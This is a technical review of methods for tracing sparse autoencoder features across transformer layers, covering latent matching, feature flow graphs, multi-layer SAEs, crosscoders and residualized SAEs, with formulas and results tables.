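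For most concepts, a direction found at one layer poorly predicts the direction at a distant layer, so researchers who steer or probe at several layers have to estimate it again at each layer or translate it. How an analysis combines layers can also change its results. Kocielnik and colleagues compared two steering vectors by calculating the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines, which cancelled out any rotation the vectors shared. Averaging each vector over the layers first would have changed their figures by a factor of about eight.

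## Can latents from separate layers be matched?

The latents of an SAE come in an arbitrary order, so latent 500 at layer 8 is unrelated to latent 500 at layer 9. To follow a concept through a model with a separate SAE for each layer, researchers have to work out which latents correspond. This is hard because feature directions in the residual stream rotate from layer to layer, and because two SAEs can divide the same content differently. SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds share only some of their latents, so some latents would lack a match even if the model changed nothing between layers.

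To illustrate the second problem, suppose the SAE for one layer has a latent for the word "evidence" that is active on 100 tokens in a collection of texts. The SAE for the next layer has one latent for evidence in court, active on 60 of those tokens, and another for scientific evidence, active on the other 40. The model has lost no information, but neither later latent is the same as the earlier one.

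### Matching latents by when they are active

The most direct approach is to check which latents are active on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, did this for adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens and 24,576 latents per layer. For each of the more than 6 billion pairs, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two latents' strengths. They also calculated three measures of overlap. If $U$ is the set of tokens on which the earlier latent is active and $D$ the set for the later one, these are

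$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}.$$

They counted a latent as passed through if it had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent in the next layer. They chose this cutoff by reading descriptions of paired latents and adjusting it until the latents in each pair seemed equivalent. Some latents passed through many layers. For example, layers 0 to 5 each had a latent for panic, and each of these had a correlation of at least 0.96 with its match in the next layer. But more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers this rose to 80%.

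These figures probably overstate how much the model itself changes. In the example, if the latents are rare and either on or off, the correlations between "evidence" and the two later latents would be about 0.77 and 0.63. With a 0.95 cutoff, this would count as one latent disappearing and two new ones appearing. Necessity is 1 for both pairs, so it does detect the split. Balcells and colleagues found real cases like this, including a layer-2 latent for "evidence" in legal, economic and scientific texts that was related to a layer-4 latent for evidence in court.

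They also looked for the missing latents in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. This suggests that the next SAE had not left them out, though it may have split or merged them.

Some groups of latents looked like logic gates. When a layer-2 latent for Estonia was active, two layer-1 latents almost always were too: one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. The researchers describe this as an AND relationship, but high necessity alone doesn't establish one. In a true AND gate, the Estonia latent would also have to be active whenever both of the others are.

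Correlation between two latents can't show that one causes the other. When Balcells and colleagues ablated earlier latents, the effect on later ones tended to be larger for more correlated pairs, but the relationship was weak. Ablating one latent at a time can miss causes if another latent carries the same information.

### One-to-one assignment

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, match latents from the SAEs' weights alone, without running any text through the model. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every latent in layer $A$ with exactly one in layer $B$. It looks for the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance between decoder directions:

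$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\| \theta_i^{A} d_i^{A} - \theta_{\pi(i)}^{B} d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \big\|^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the JumpReLU threshold of latent $i$. Multiplying the decoder direction by the threshold, and dividing the encoder weights by it, leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Balagansky and colleagues call this folding. It helps because residual-stream vectors get longer with depth and the thresholds grow with them, so the folded directions reflect the typical scale of each layer. (The full method also compares encoder weights and biases, but the decoder alone did about as well.)

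One-to-one assignment goes wrong when a latent splits. To see how, add a second latent to the earlier layer of the example, for the word "jury", and suppose it has no successor in the later layer. These are the cosine similarities:

| Earlier latent | Court evidence | Scientific evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Jury | 0.4 | 0 |

If all the folded directions have the same length, minimizing the squared distance is the same as maximizing the sum of the cosines. If "evidence" is paired with "court evidence", then "jury" must be paired with "scientific evidence", and the cosines sum to 0.8. The other assignment pairs "evidence" with "scientific evidence" and "jury" with "court evidence". Its cosines sum to 1.1, so the method chooses it. As a result, "evidence" doesn't get its closest match, and "jury" appears to have turned into "court evidence". Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge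 that some latents don't fit one-to-one matching.

The method was tested on Gemma 2 2B by having a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the first ten layers, but more did after that. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually and remained noticeable for about five layers.

The poor results in early layers may come partly from the SAEs. In the first five layers, their L0 ranged from 59 to 141, while in most later layers it was between 70 and 85. A dictionary that uses 141 latents per token will divide a vector differently from one that uses 59. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0, the matched latents explained more of the next layer's variance.

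They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the vector after one layer, replaced each latent with its match in the next layer's dictionary, and used the decoded result in place of the next layer's output. From layer 10 on, this reduced prediction quality only slightly. But passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well, so the result mostly reflects how little a single late layer changes the residual stream.

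### Where did a latent come from?

A latent with no close match in the previous layer may be one that the current layer has just written. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, look for its origin in three places: the residual stream before the layer ($R$), the layer's attention output ($A$) and its MLP output ($M$). For a latent with decoder direction $d$ after the layer, they find the most similar latent in each of the three dictionaries:

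$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, A, M\}.$$

All directions have length 1, so these are cosine similarities. The scores give four cases:

| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(A)}$ or $s^{(M)}$ | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Already present, then processed by this layer |
| Low | At least one high | Newly created by this layer |
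| Low | Both low | Unexplained |

This method can match several later latents to the same earlier one, so it handles the example correctly. It matches both "court evidence" and "scientific evidence" to "evidence" and leaves "jury" unmatched. But when a later latent merges two earlier ones, the method matches it to only one of them. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, this method predicted the next layer's vector better than one-to-one assignment did.

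To check the scores, Laptev and colleagues recorded which of a latent's three matches were active when the latent was. Latents with a high MLP score and a low residual score tended to be active together with their MLP match, but the largest group of active latents had no active match. After about layer 18 of 26, fewer latents came from the MLP alone and more were carried over, which suggests that late layers create fewer new features. The 80% turnover in late layers of GPT-2 may not contradict this, because a correlation of 0.95 is a very strict test and the models are different.

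The identified origins also depend on the dictionaries. Attention was rarely the source in Gemma 2 2B but was a common one in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma and suspect that these weren't good enough.

In a causal test, researchers removed a latent's match from the vector and checked whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. When a latent had active matches in both the residual stream and the MLP or attention output, removing only one of them often did not switch it off.

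Laptev and colleagues follow a latent over many layers by chaining the closest matches into a flow graph. One graph starts from a particle physics latent at layer 24 and leads back through latents for gauge bosons, quarks and measurements. At layer 7, the best match in the previous layer is about dark matter and has a similarity of only 0.30, while an MLP latent for datasets has a similarity of 0.82. They treat this as an existing feature that the MLP modified, but under their own scheme a low residual score and a high MLP score suggest a new feature. The method always returns a closest match, so the chain continues anyway to layer 0, where it ends with a latent described as "neglect or care in familial relationships". A weak match makes the rest of the chain unreliable, so there is little reason to trust this one below layer 7.

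### Steering at several layers

If a flow graph does follow one concept, changing all its latents a little should work better than changing one of them a lot. Laptev and colleagues tested this by rescaling the latents' contributions:

$$h' = h + (r-1) \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Setting $r = 0$ removes the latents. One experiment, which aimed to suppress the topic of advanced physics, started with ten latents from layers 3 to 24. Flow graphs built from these latents were used to find related ones, and those that looked relevant were kept. Gemma 2 2B then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated how much the text was about physics and how coherent it was. Intervening at every layer up to a chosen one gave better combined scores than intervening at a single layer and was less sensitive to the choice of $r$.

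They also tried steering the text toward four topics, including weddings and religion, by adding latents' decoder directions at several layers. This usually made the topic stronger than single-layer steering did, but it could make the text less coherent.

This is fairly thin evidence for multi-layer steering, because each task used only one prompt and the researchers chose many of the latents by hand. They also didn't compare it with prompting or the other simple methods that have done better than SAE steering.

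The graphs may be more useful for explaining the side effects of steering. Other researchers had found that strongly steering a layer-12 latent for London produced text about fashion and exhibitions. The latent's flow graph passes through fashion latents in earlier layers, so it may still carry some of that meaning.

### Matches over longer distances

Laptev and colleagues build long chains from short steps because latents at distant layers are hard to compare directly. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) found in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that chaining can make the comparison worse.

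Their own method represents a latent by the tokens that activate it most strongly instead of by its decoder direction. To compare latents $i$ and $j$ from two layers, they take each latent's top tokens and look up the vectors $z$ for all of them at the same layer. This gives two clouds of points, with more weight on stronger activations. The distance between the latents is the least total movement that turns one cloud into the other:

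$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\; c(z_p, z_q),$$

where $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from point $p$ to point $q$ and $c$ is the cost of moving it. The directions in the two dictionaries no longer have to agree, because all the points are at one layer.

The table gives the percentage of matched latent pairs in GPT-2's residual stream that a language model judged similar from their descriptions. "Step by step" means matching adjacent layers and chaining the results.

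| Layers | Cao and colleagues | Closest cosine | One-to-one assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| 5 and 11, directly | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| 5 and 11, step by step | not tested | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 0 and 11, directly | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| 0 and 11, step by step | not tested | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Errors accumulate along a chain of matches. If each of the six steps from layer 5 to layer 11 had an independent 66.2% chance of being right, only about 8% of the chains would be right, close to the 7.8% in the table. Direct matching is more accurate but still fails for roughly four latents in five, some of which may have no counterpart.

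The new method had a much larger advantage on Gemma 2 2B, with 58.6% for layers 12 and 13 compared with 20.4% for cosine matching and 17.2% for one-to-one assignment. But those SAEs were for MLP outputs, and nothing carries one MLP's output unchanged into the next's, so there is less reason to expect the directions to match. The test also favours the new method somewhat, because both the descriptions and the matches come from the tokens that activate each latent.

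### Does cosine similarity find the causal transitions?

Matching descriptions still don't show that one latent produces another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched for causal transitions without using cosine similarity, then checked how many of them cosine similarity would have found.

They define a transition as a triple, $s + u \to t$. Here $s$ is a latent in the residual stream before a layer, $u$ is a latent in that layer's MLP output, and $t$ is a latent in the residual stream after the layer. The main experiment used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and three TopK SAEs, each with 33,024 latents and 100 active per token. It had four steps:

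1. They ran 20 million tokens through the model and measured how much the MLP changed each target latent. If $m$ is the MLP's output and $h$ the vector after the layer, the change is $\Delta_t = f_t(h) - f_t(h - m)$.
2. At each token, they kept the triples with the largest values of $|f_s\, f_u\, \Delta_t|$. This gave 199 million candidates, and removing those with too few occurrences left 262,735.
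3. They ranked the remaining triples by an interaction score, which is high when $t$ is stronger with $s$ and $u$ together than their separate effects would predict:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[f_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[f_t]}{\sigma_t}.$$

4. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, they removed $u$'s contribution from the MLP output and measured the new strength $\tilde f_t$ of the target:

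$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde f_t \mid s,u]}{\sigma_t}.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_t$ puts targets with different typical strengths on the same scale. An effect counts as strong if $|A| \ge 2$. For each strong triple, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of $s$ and $t$, and between those of $u$ and $t$.

| | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 |
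|---|---|---|
| Candidate triples | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Triples tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, a cutoff of 0.7 would therefore have missed most of the transitions. A high cosine is still good evidence of a strong effect. Of the 3,211 triples in which $u$ and $t$ had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% had a strong effect, compared with about 14% of the others. In these cases the MLP probably writes the target feature directly, but they make up only 6% of the strong effects.

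The way an SAE reads the stream helps explain this. Removing $u$ changes the target's encoder output by $f_u\,(w_t \cdot d_u)$, where $w_t$ is the target's encoder direction. If $u$ and $t$ have nearly the same decoder direction, the dot product is usually large, because a latent's encoder and decoder directions tend to be similar. But the effect also depends on $u$'s strength, $f_u$, which cosine similarity ignores. A latent with strength 10 and a dot product of 0.3 changes the target's encoder output by 3, while one with strength 1 and a dot product of 0.9 changes it by only 0.9.

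The 88% shouldn't be taken too literally, for three reasons. The same $u$ and $t$ can appear in many triples with different $s$, so it isn't a percentage of distinct links. Strong effects also include cases where $u$ suppresses $t$, and we wouldn't expect a high positive cosine there. Finally, the cutoff may be lenient for rare latents. If $\sigma_t$ is computed over all tokens, a latent that is active at strength 1 on 0.1% of them has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a change of 0.06 would count as strong.

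The experiment also gives better evidence that $u$ affects $t$ than that the transition depends on $s$, because the main ablation removes only $u$, and only where $s$ is active. In a smaller check, Droste and colleagues removed $s$ instead and found a strong effect on $u$ in 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. So $s$ often seems to matter because the MLP uses it as input, even when its direction is nothing like $t$'s.

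They call the Gemma result a preliminary check because they tested only the highest-ranked triples. Cosine similarity also did better on Gemma. Choosing the 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between $u$ and $t$ would have recovered 68% of the strong effects they found, though using the cosine between $s$ and $t$ would have recovered only 14%. They leave open how far the results depend on the model, the layer, the SAE design and how they narrowed down the candidates. They also haven't tested transitions that depend on what attention writes.

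### Low persistence in a model of cells

Matching latents by direction and matching them by activity can give almost opposite answers. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs with 4,608 latents each on Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that processes the genes of a single cell instead of words. Only 2 to 3% of a layer's latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any latent in an adjacent layer. Of the latents in layer 0, 114 had a match in layer 1, 10 had one in layer 8, and none had one in layer 12 or later.

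The few latents that persisted across layers were also the least informative. About 60% of the short-lived latents in layer 0 matched a known biological process or another database entry, compared with 4% of those that persisted for four layers or more.

Yet between 97.4% and 99.8% of latents had a strong link to some latent five or six layers later. Kendiukhov measured these links with pointwise mutual information,

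$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

and counted any value above 3, which means that two latents are active together more than eight times as often as chance would predict. This is a lenient test of information flow, because each latent has thousands of possible partners and two latents that respond to the same gene can pass it without any causal link.

Rotation at the rate measured in small language models can't explain Geneformer's low match rate, since it would leave a cosine of 0.87 between adjacent layers. Geneformer's feature directions may rotate faster, or its layers may replace most of their features. But each SAE was trained on only a million token positions, and SAEs trained on little data can match poorly even when they come from the same layer. Without a comparison between two SAEs for the same Geneformer layer, it isn't clear how much of the low match rate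 comes from the model and how much from the SAEs.

One way around this is to train the dictionaries to correspond from the start. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains each layer's latents to predict which latents will be active in the next layer, and how strongly. Across eight language models, latents in adjacent layers corresponded more closely than with ordinary SAEs. Kaneko and colleagues caution that this is partly what the training rewards, so they rely more on ablation and steering tests as evidence that the latents are useful.

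## Can one dictionary follow a concept through all layers?

Researchers can train on several layers together to avoid matching latents from separate SAEs. A multi-layer SAE uses the same weights at every layer, while a crosscoder gives each latent its own weights at each layer. Residualized SAEs keep a separate dictionary for each layer but encode only what an earlier layer doesn't predict. Each design builds in an assumption about what happens to a concept between layers, and that assumption partly determines what the design can find.

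### The same weights at every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single TopK SAE on the residual-stream vectors from all layers of a model, treating each vector as a separate training example. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$f(h_{t,\ell}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h_{t,\ell} - b)\big), \qquad \hat h_{t,\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(h_{t,\ell}) + b.$$

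None of the weights depend on $\ell$, so each latent has one direction for the whole model, though its strength can differ from layer to layer. Residual-stream vectors get longer with depth, so the training loss uses the fraction of variance unexplained to keep the late layers from dominating it.

One dictionary was enough for reconstruction. In the first five layers of Pythia-70M, a multi-layer SAE with 32,768 latents left 7 to 14% of the variance unexplained, about the same as five separate SAEs of that size, each tested on its own layer. The separate SAEs transferred badly to other layers, and the one for the first layer left 68% unexplained when applied four layers later.

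Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active at later ones. To check this, they turned the strengths of latent $i$ on one token into a distribution over layers:

$$P(L=\ell \mid T=t,\, J=i) = \frac{f_i(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} f_i(h_{t,\ell'})}.$$

Here $L$, $T$ and $J$ stand for the layer, the token and the latent. If the latent is active at only one layer, the variance of $L$ is zero. They then calculated two ratios:

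$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad \text{per token} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

The pooled ratio compares the spread of a typical latent over all its tokens with the spread of all latents together. The per-token ratio measures how much of the latent's spread occurs within single tokens.

In a 12-layer model whose overall activity is spread evenly across its layers, $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ is 11.9. The table shows what the ratios would be in such a model if every latent behaved like the one described.

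| Where the latent is active | Variance over all tokens | Variance within a token | Pooled ratio | Per-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 on half its tokens, layer 8 on the rest | 9 | 0 | 76% | 0% |
| Layers 2 to 8 equally, on every token | 4 | 4 | 34% | 100% |

Lawson and colleagues expected the kind of persistence shown in the second row, but their results look much more like the first. Across eight models, the pooled ratio was 54 to 88% and the per-token ratio about 1 to 10%. Their 2024 preprint, which covered only four Pythia models, gave 54 to 86% and about 1%. So a latent is usually active at only one layer or a few neighbouring layers on a given token, and those layers vary between tokens.

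With a pooled variance of 9, a per-token ratio of 1% corresponds to a variance of 0.09, and 10% to 0.9. A latent that is equally active at two neighbouring layers has a variance of 0.25, and one that is equally active at three has a variance of 0.67. So a ratio of 1% means that most latents are confined to one layer, while 10% allows for latents that are active across a few neighbouring layers.

A high pooled ratio doesn't show that a latent means the same thing at each layer. The model might detect a concept earlier on some tokens than on others, or the same direction might have different meanings at different depths.

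### Is rotation to blame?

A latent with one fixed direction will stop detecting a concept whose direction rotates between layers. Lawson and colleagues tested whether this was the main reason latents stayed active over few layers. They used the tuned lens to translate every vector into last-layer coordinates before encoding it, and reversed the translation after decoding. Latents did not stay active over many more layers, which suggests that rotation was not the main problem.

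They didn't. The per-token ratio rose slightly in most of the models tested, while the pooled ratio fell to between 37 and 41%. According to the table above, both changes point toward more persistence, so rotation may be part of the explanation. But most activity on a single token was still concentrated in a few layers.

The decoder directions are also evidence against a simple version of the rotation hypothesis, in which the dictionary learns a separate latent for each layer's version of a concept. If a concept's direction turned 29 degrees per layer, the rate Oskin measured in small models, the latents for adjacent layers would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87. In the multi-layer SAEs without the tuned lens, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was only 0.18 to 0.28, so the dictionaries don't seem to consist mainly of slightly rotated copies.

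Still, the tuned lens is an imperfect test because it is trained to match the model's final output rather than to keep each concept in a fixed direction. Fitting a rotation to the activations themselves would be a more direct test. TopK could also produce short-lived latents without any rotation. A concept may stay in the vector at full strength but drop out of the 32 largest encoder outputs because later layers have written stronger features.

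Some later designs keep a shared dictionary but encode only one layer per token. RouteSAE uses a learned router to choose the layer. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, instead choose the layer that matters most for the next token $x_{t+1}$, scoring each one by

$$s_\ell(t) = h_{t,\ell} \cdot \nabla_{h_{t,\ell}} \log p(x_{t+1}).$$

On Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the chosen vector with ScopeSAE's reconstruction lowered cross-entropy (the average loss on the next token) by 0.20, while RouteSAE raised it by 0.11. A tuned-lens SAE from Lawson and colleagues had already lowered the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.08, though Zeng and colleagues knew of no earlier SAE that improved on the original activations. The score that ScopeSAE uses to decide where to intervene also depends on the correct next token, so some of its improvement could come from using the answer. A method that encodes only one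 layer per token can't follow a concept through the layers on that token.

### Crosscoders: separate weights, one strength

A crosscoder allows a concept's direction to change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, add up evidence from all layers to get one strength per latent, and then use that strength to rebuild every layer:

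$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\ell}.$$

The decoder direction $d_i^{\ell}$ can be different at each layer. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and penalizes each latent by the total length of its decoder directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \|h_\ell - \hat h_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^{\ell}\|.$$

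A crosscoder can make a description of the model much shorter. Suppose two features are present in five consecutive layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents (5 + 5 + 3), while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a single crosscoder for all 18 layers of a model to 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. However, at large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

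Most of the crosscoder's latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer, with shorter ones before and after. The vectors' directions were more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where the vectors were long. Lindsey and colleagues separately trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Many latents appeared in both places, but often with rather different directions, so MLPs seem to write some existing features back along new directions, which would contribute to the drift.

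A crosscoder latent has one strength for all layers, and its decoder lengths fix how its contribution varies with depth, so this profile is the same on every token. If the model detects French at layer 3 in one text and at layer 9 in another, a single latent can't show the difference. Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar design, with the layers joined into one long vector, but dropped it partly because it gives no separate activation for each layer. They also found that a latent's active layer varies between tokens, which a single crosscoder latent can't represent.

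A crosscoder that reads from every layer also uses later activations to determine what was present earlier. Weakly causal crosscoders avoid this by having each latent read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. In the 18-layer experiment, they needed dictionaries three to four times larger to reach the same loss. McDougall and colleagues released crosscoders of this type for all five Gemma 3 models, each covering four layers between about a quarter and 85% of the way through the network. They built the starting dictionaries from single-layer SAEs. Joining these SAEs directly gave several latents for nearly the same concept, so they skipped later latents that closely matched ones they had already chosen.

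### Writing to eight layers but reading from two

Long decoder directions at many layers might suggest that a crosscoder latent represents a concept spanning those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this using crosscoders for eight middle layers of four models. They defined two scores, norm coherence $c^{\text{n}}$ and functional coherence $c^{\text{f}}$:

$$c^{\text{n}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_i^{\ell}\|}{\max_\ell \|d_i^{\ell}\|}, \qquad c^{\text{f}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell S_i^{\ell}}, \qquad S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{f_i - f_i^{(\ell \to 0)}}{f_i + \epsilon}\right|\right].$$

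Here $f_i^{(\ell \to 0)}$ is the latent's strength when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both scores range from 1, when the latent depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all eight.

Norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, and that the norm-based measure had hidden this. (A functional score of 2 need not mean exactly two layers. One main layer and seven others that each matter a seventh as much would give the same score.)

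The gap is real but may not be a failure, because norm coherence measures which layers a latent writes to, while functional coherence measures which layers it reads from. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in all eight layers. One encoder could read it from a single layer, and another could read all eight with a weight of one eighth each. Both would return a strength of 1 on every token and give identical reconstructions, but their functional coherence would be 1 and 8. A weakly causal crosscoder always scores 1 because its encoder reads only one layer. Low functional coherence therefore doesn't show that the concept is missing from the other layers.

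For example, a latent in the paper that detects digits had a functional coherence of 1.0, although a digit's identity is probably available at more than one of the eight layers.

### Factorized and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues propose two changes to the crosscoder, which together make an fmxcoder. The first links the weights of different layers. In a standard crosscoder, each layer has its own independent encoder matrix. An fmxcoder builds each encoder weight, for coordinate $j$ of the residual stream, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$, from three small matrices:

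$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\, G^{(2)}_i\, G^{(3)}_\ell\big).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All latents share the matrix $G^{(3)}_\ell$, so an update based on one latent can change how the others read layer $\ell$. The decoder has the same structure. The main experiments use matrix sizes that give the same total number of parameters as a standard crosscoder.

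The second change is masking, which sets each layer's input to the encoder to zero with probability $p$ during training, independently for each token. The decoder still has to rebuild all eight layers, including the masked ones, so a latent that reads only one layer can't help the reconstruction when that layer is masked.

The table gives F1 scores, averaged over six classification tasks, for the single latent that best identifies each class. The masked version uses $p = 0.05$.

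| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorized only | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Both versions had a mean squared reconstruction error roughly 25 to 50% lower than the standard crosscoder's. On Gemma 2 2B, the error was still higher than for separate SAEs (about 2.0 versus 1.6). The table's comparison with SAEs is also slightly uneven, because a crosscoder latent can use eight layers and an SAE latent only one. Each result comes from a single training run.

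Factorization alone gave the highest probing F1 scores, but its functional coherence stayed at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled the coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points. The latents therefore improved for classification without reading from more layers.

### Does masking discover cross-layer features or encourage them?

The two encoders from the earlier example show what masking rewards. With $p = 0.05$, the encoder that reads one layer misses the concept completely on 5% of tokens, so its average squared error is 0.05. The other loses only an eighth of its reading for each masked layer. Its average squared error is

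$$\frac{p(1-p)}{8} + p^2 \approx 0.008,$$

about six times lower. Training would favour the second encoder even though the language model and the concept are exactly the same in both cases.

Masking seems to encourage coherence, and the ablations by Demou and colleagues support that reading. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose steadily with the masking probability, from about 2 without masking to about 4 at $p = 0.1$. Without masking, it stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 even when they cut the number of parameters to an eighth. They conclude that masking pressure, not dictionary capacity, determines coherence. Masking is also almost the same operation as the test, since both replace one layer of the encoder's input with zeros. Training with masking therefore optimizes almost directly for a better result on that test.

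High coherence does show redundancy between layers. The crosscoder can estimate a latent's strength from masked input only if the remaining layers contain enough information, so a feature that exists at one layer, with nothing correlated elsewhere, would still have a low score. But the test doesn't show whether the model treats the redundant copies as one feature, because it changes only the crosscoder's input and never the model's forward pass.

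The most coherent latents in a masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B were easy to describe. Some responded to verbs of advocacy, such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", and others to US states and cities. The least coherent responded to digits, brackets and fragments of words. GPT-4o mini classified between 1,195 and 3,319 latents per masked fmxcoder as representing a meaning rather than a surface pattern, compared with 128 to 405 in standard crosscoders. The two kinds of model differ in both factorization and masking, so this comparison can't show that reading from more layers made the latents more meaningful.

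### Encoding only what is new

Residualized SAEs don't use one latent for a concept at every layer. They try to encode it only where it first appears. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from each one to the next. If $h_m$ is the vector at the $m$-th chosen layer, the map and what it leaves unexplained are

$$h_{m+1} \approx A_m h_m + c_m, \qquad r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m).$$

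The first chosen layer gets an ordinary SAE. Every later SAE is trained on the residual $r_{m+1}$, and the full vector is rebuilt by chaining the maps:

$$\hat h_{m+1} = A_m \hat h_m + c_m + \hat r_{m+1}.$$

A rotation is a linear map, so $A_m$ can represent any rotation that all concepts share. If a concept has direction $d$ at one layer and the layers in between only rotate it, its direction at the next chosen layer is about $A_m d$, and the second SAE doesn't need a latent for it.

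However, "new" here means "not predictable by an affine map from the same token's earlier vector", not necessarily "computed since then". If later layers always respond to French by writing a vector that favours French words, the map can learn to predict that vector, and the SAE won't encode it. Information that attention brings from another token can count as new even if the model computed it many layers earlier. In the indirect object task, for example, "Mary" could count as new at the final "to".

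Poduval and colleagues compared the method with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. Both used 65,536 latents per layer, with between 40 and 320 active. The residualized SAEs explained 78 to 86% of the variance in the original vectors, compared with 82 to 90% for the ordinary SAEs. This is expected because the affine maps have already removed the part that is easiest to predict. The residualized SAEs' decoder directions also overlapped less. With 80 active latents, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary SAEs.

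### Replacing several layers at once

Residualized SAEs showed their main advantage when reconstructions replaced the model's activations at all the chosen layers. When every SAE received activations from an unmodified forward pass, residualized SAEs gave a lower cross-entropy at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, their cross-entropy was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact model.

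Replacing the layers in order during one forward pass is harder, because each later SAE receives vectors that earlier replacements have changed. A residualized SAE partly corrects for this because its input is the current vector minus the prediction from the previous *reconstruction*, so an earlier error that spreads through the affine map largely cancels out. In this test, ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, but residualized SAEs overtook them at 160 and 320. With too few active latents, the SAE can't encode enough of the residual, and the affine map can't supply what is missing.

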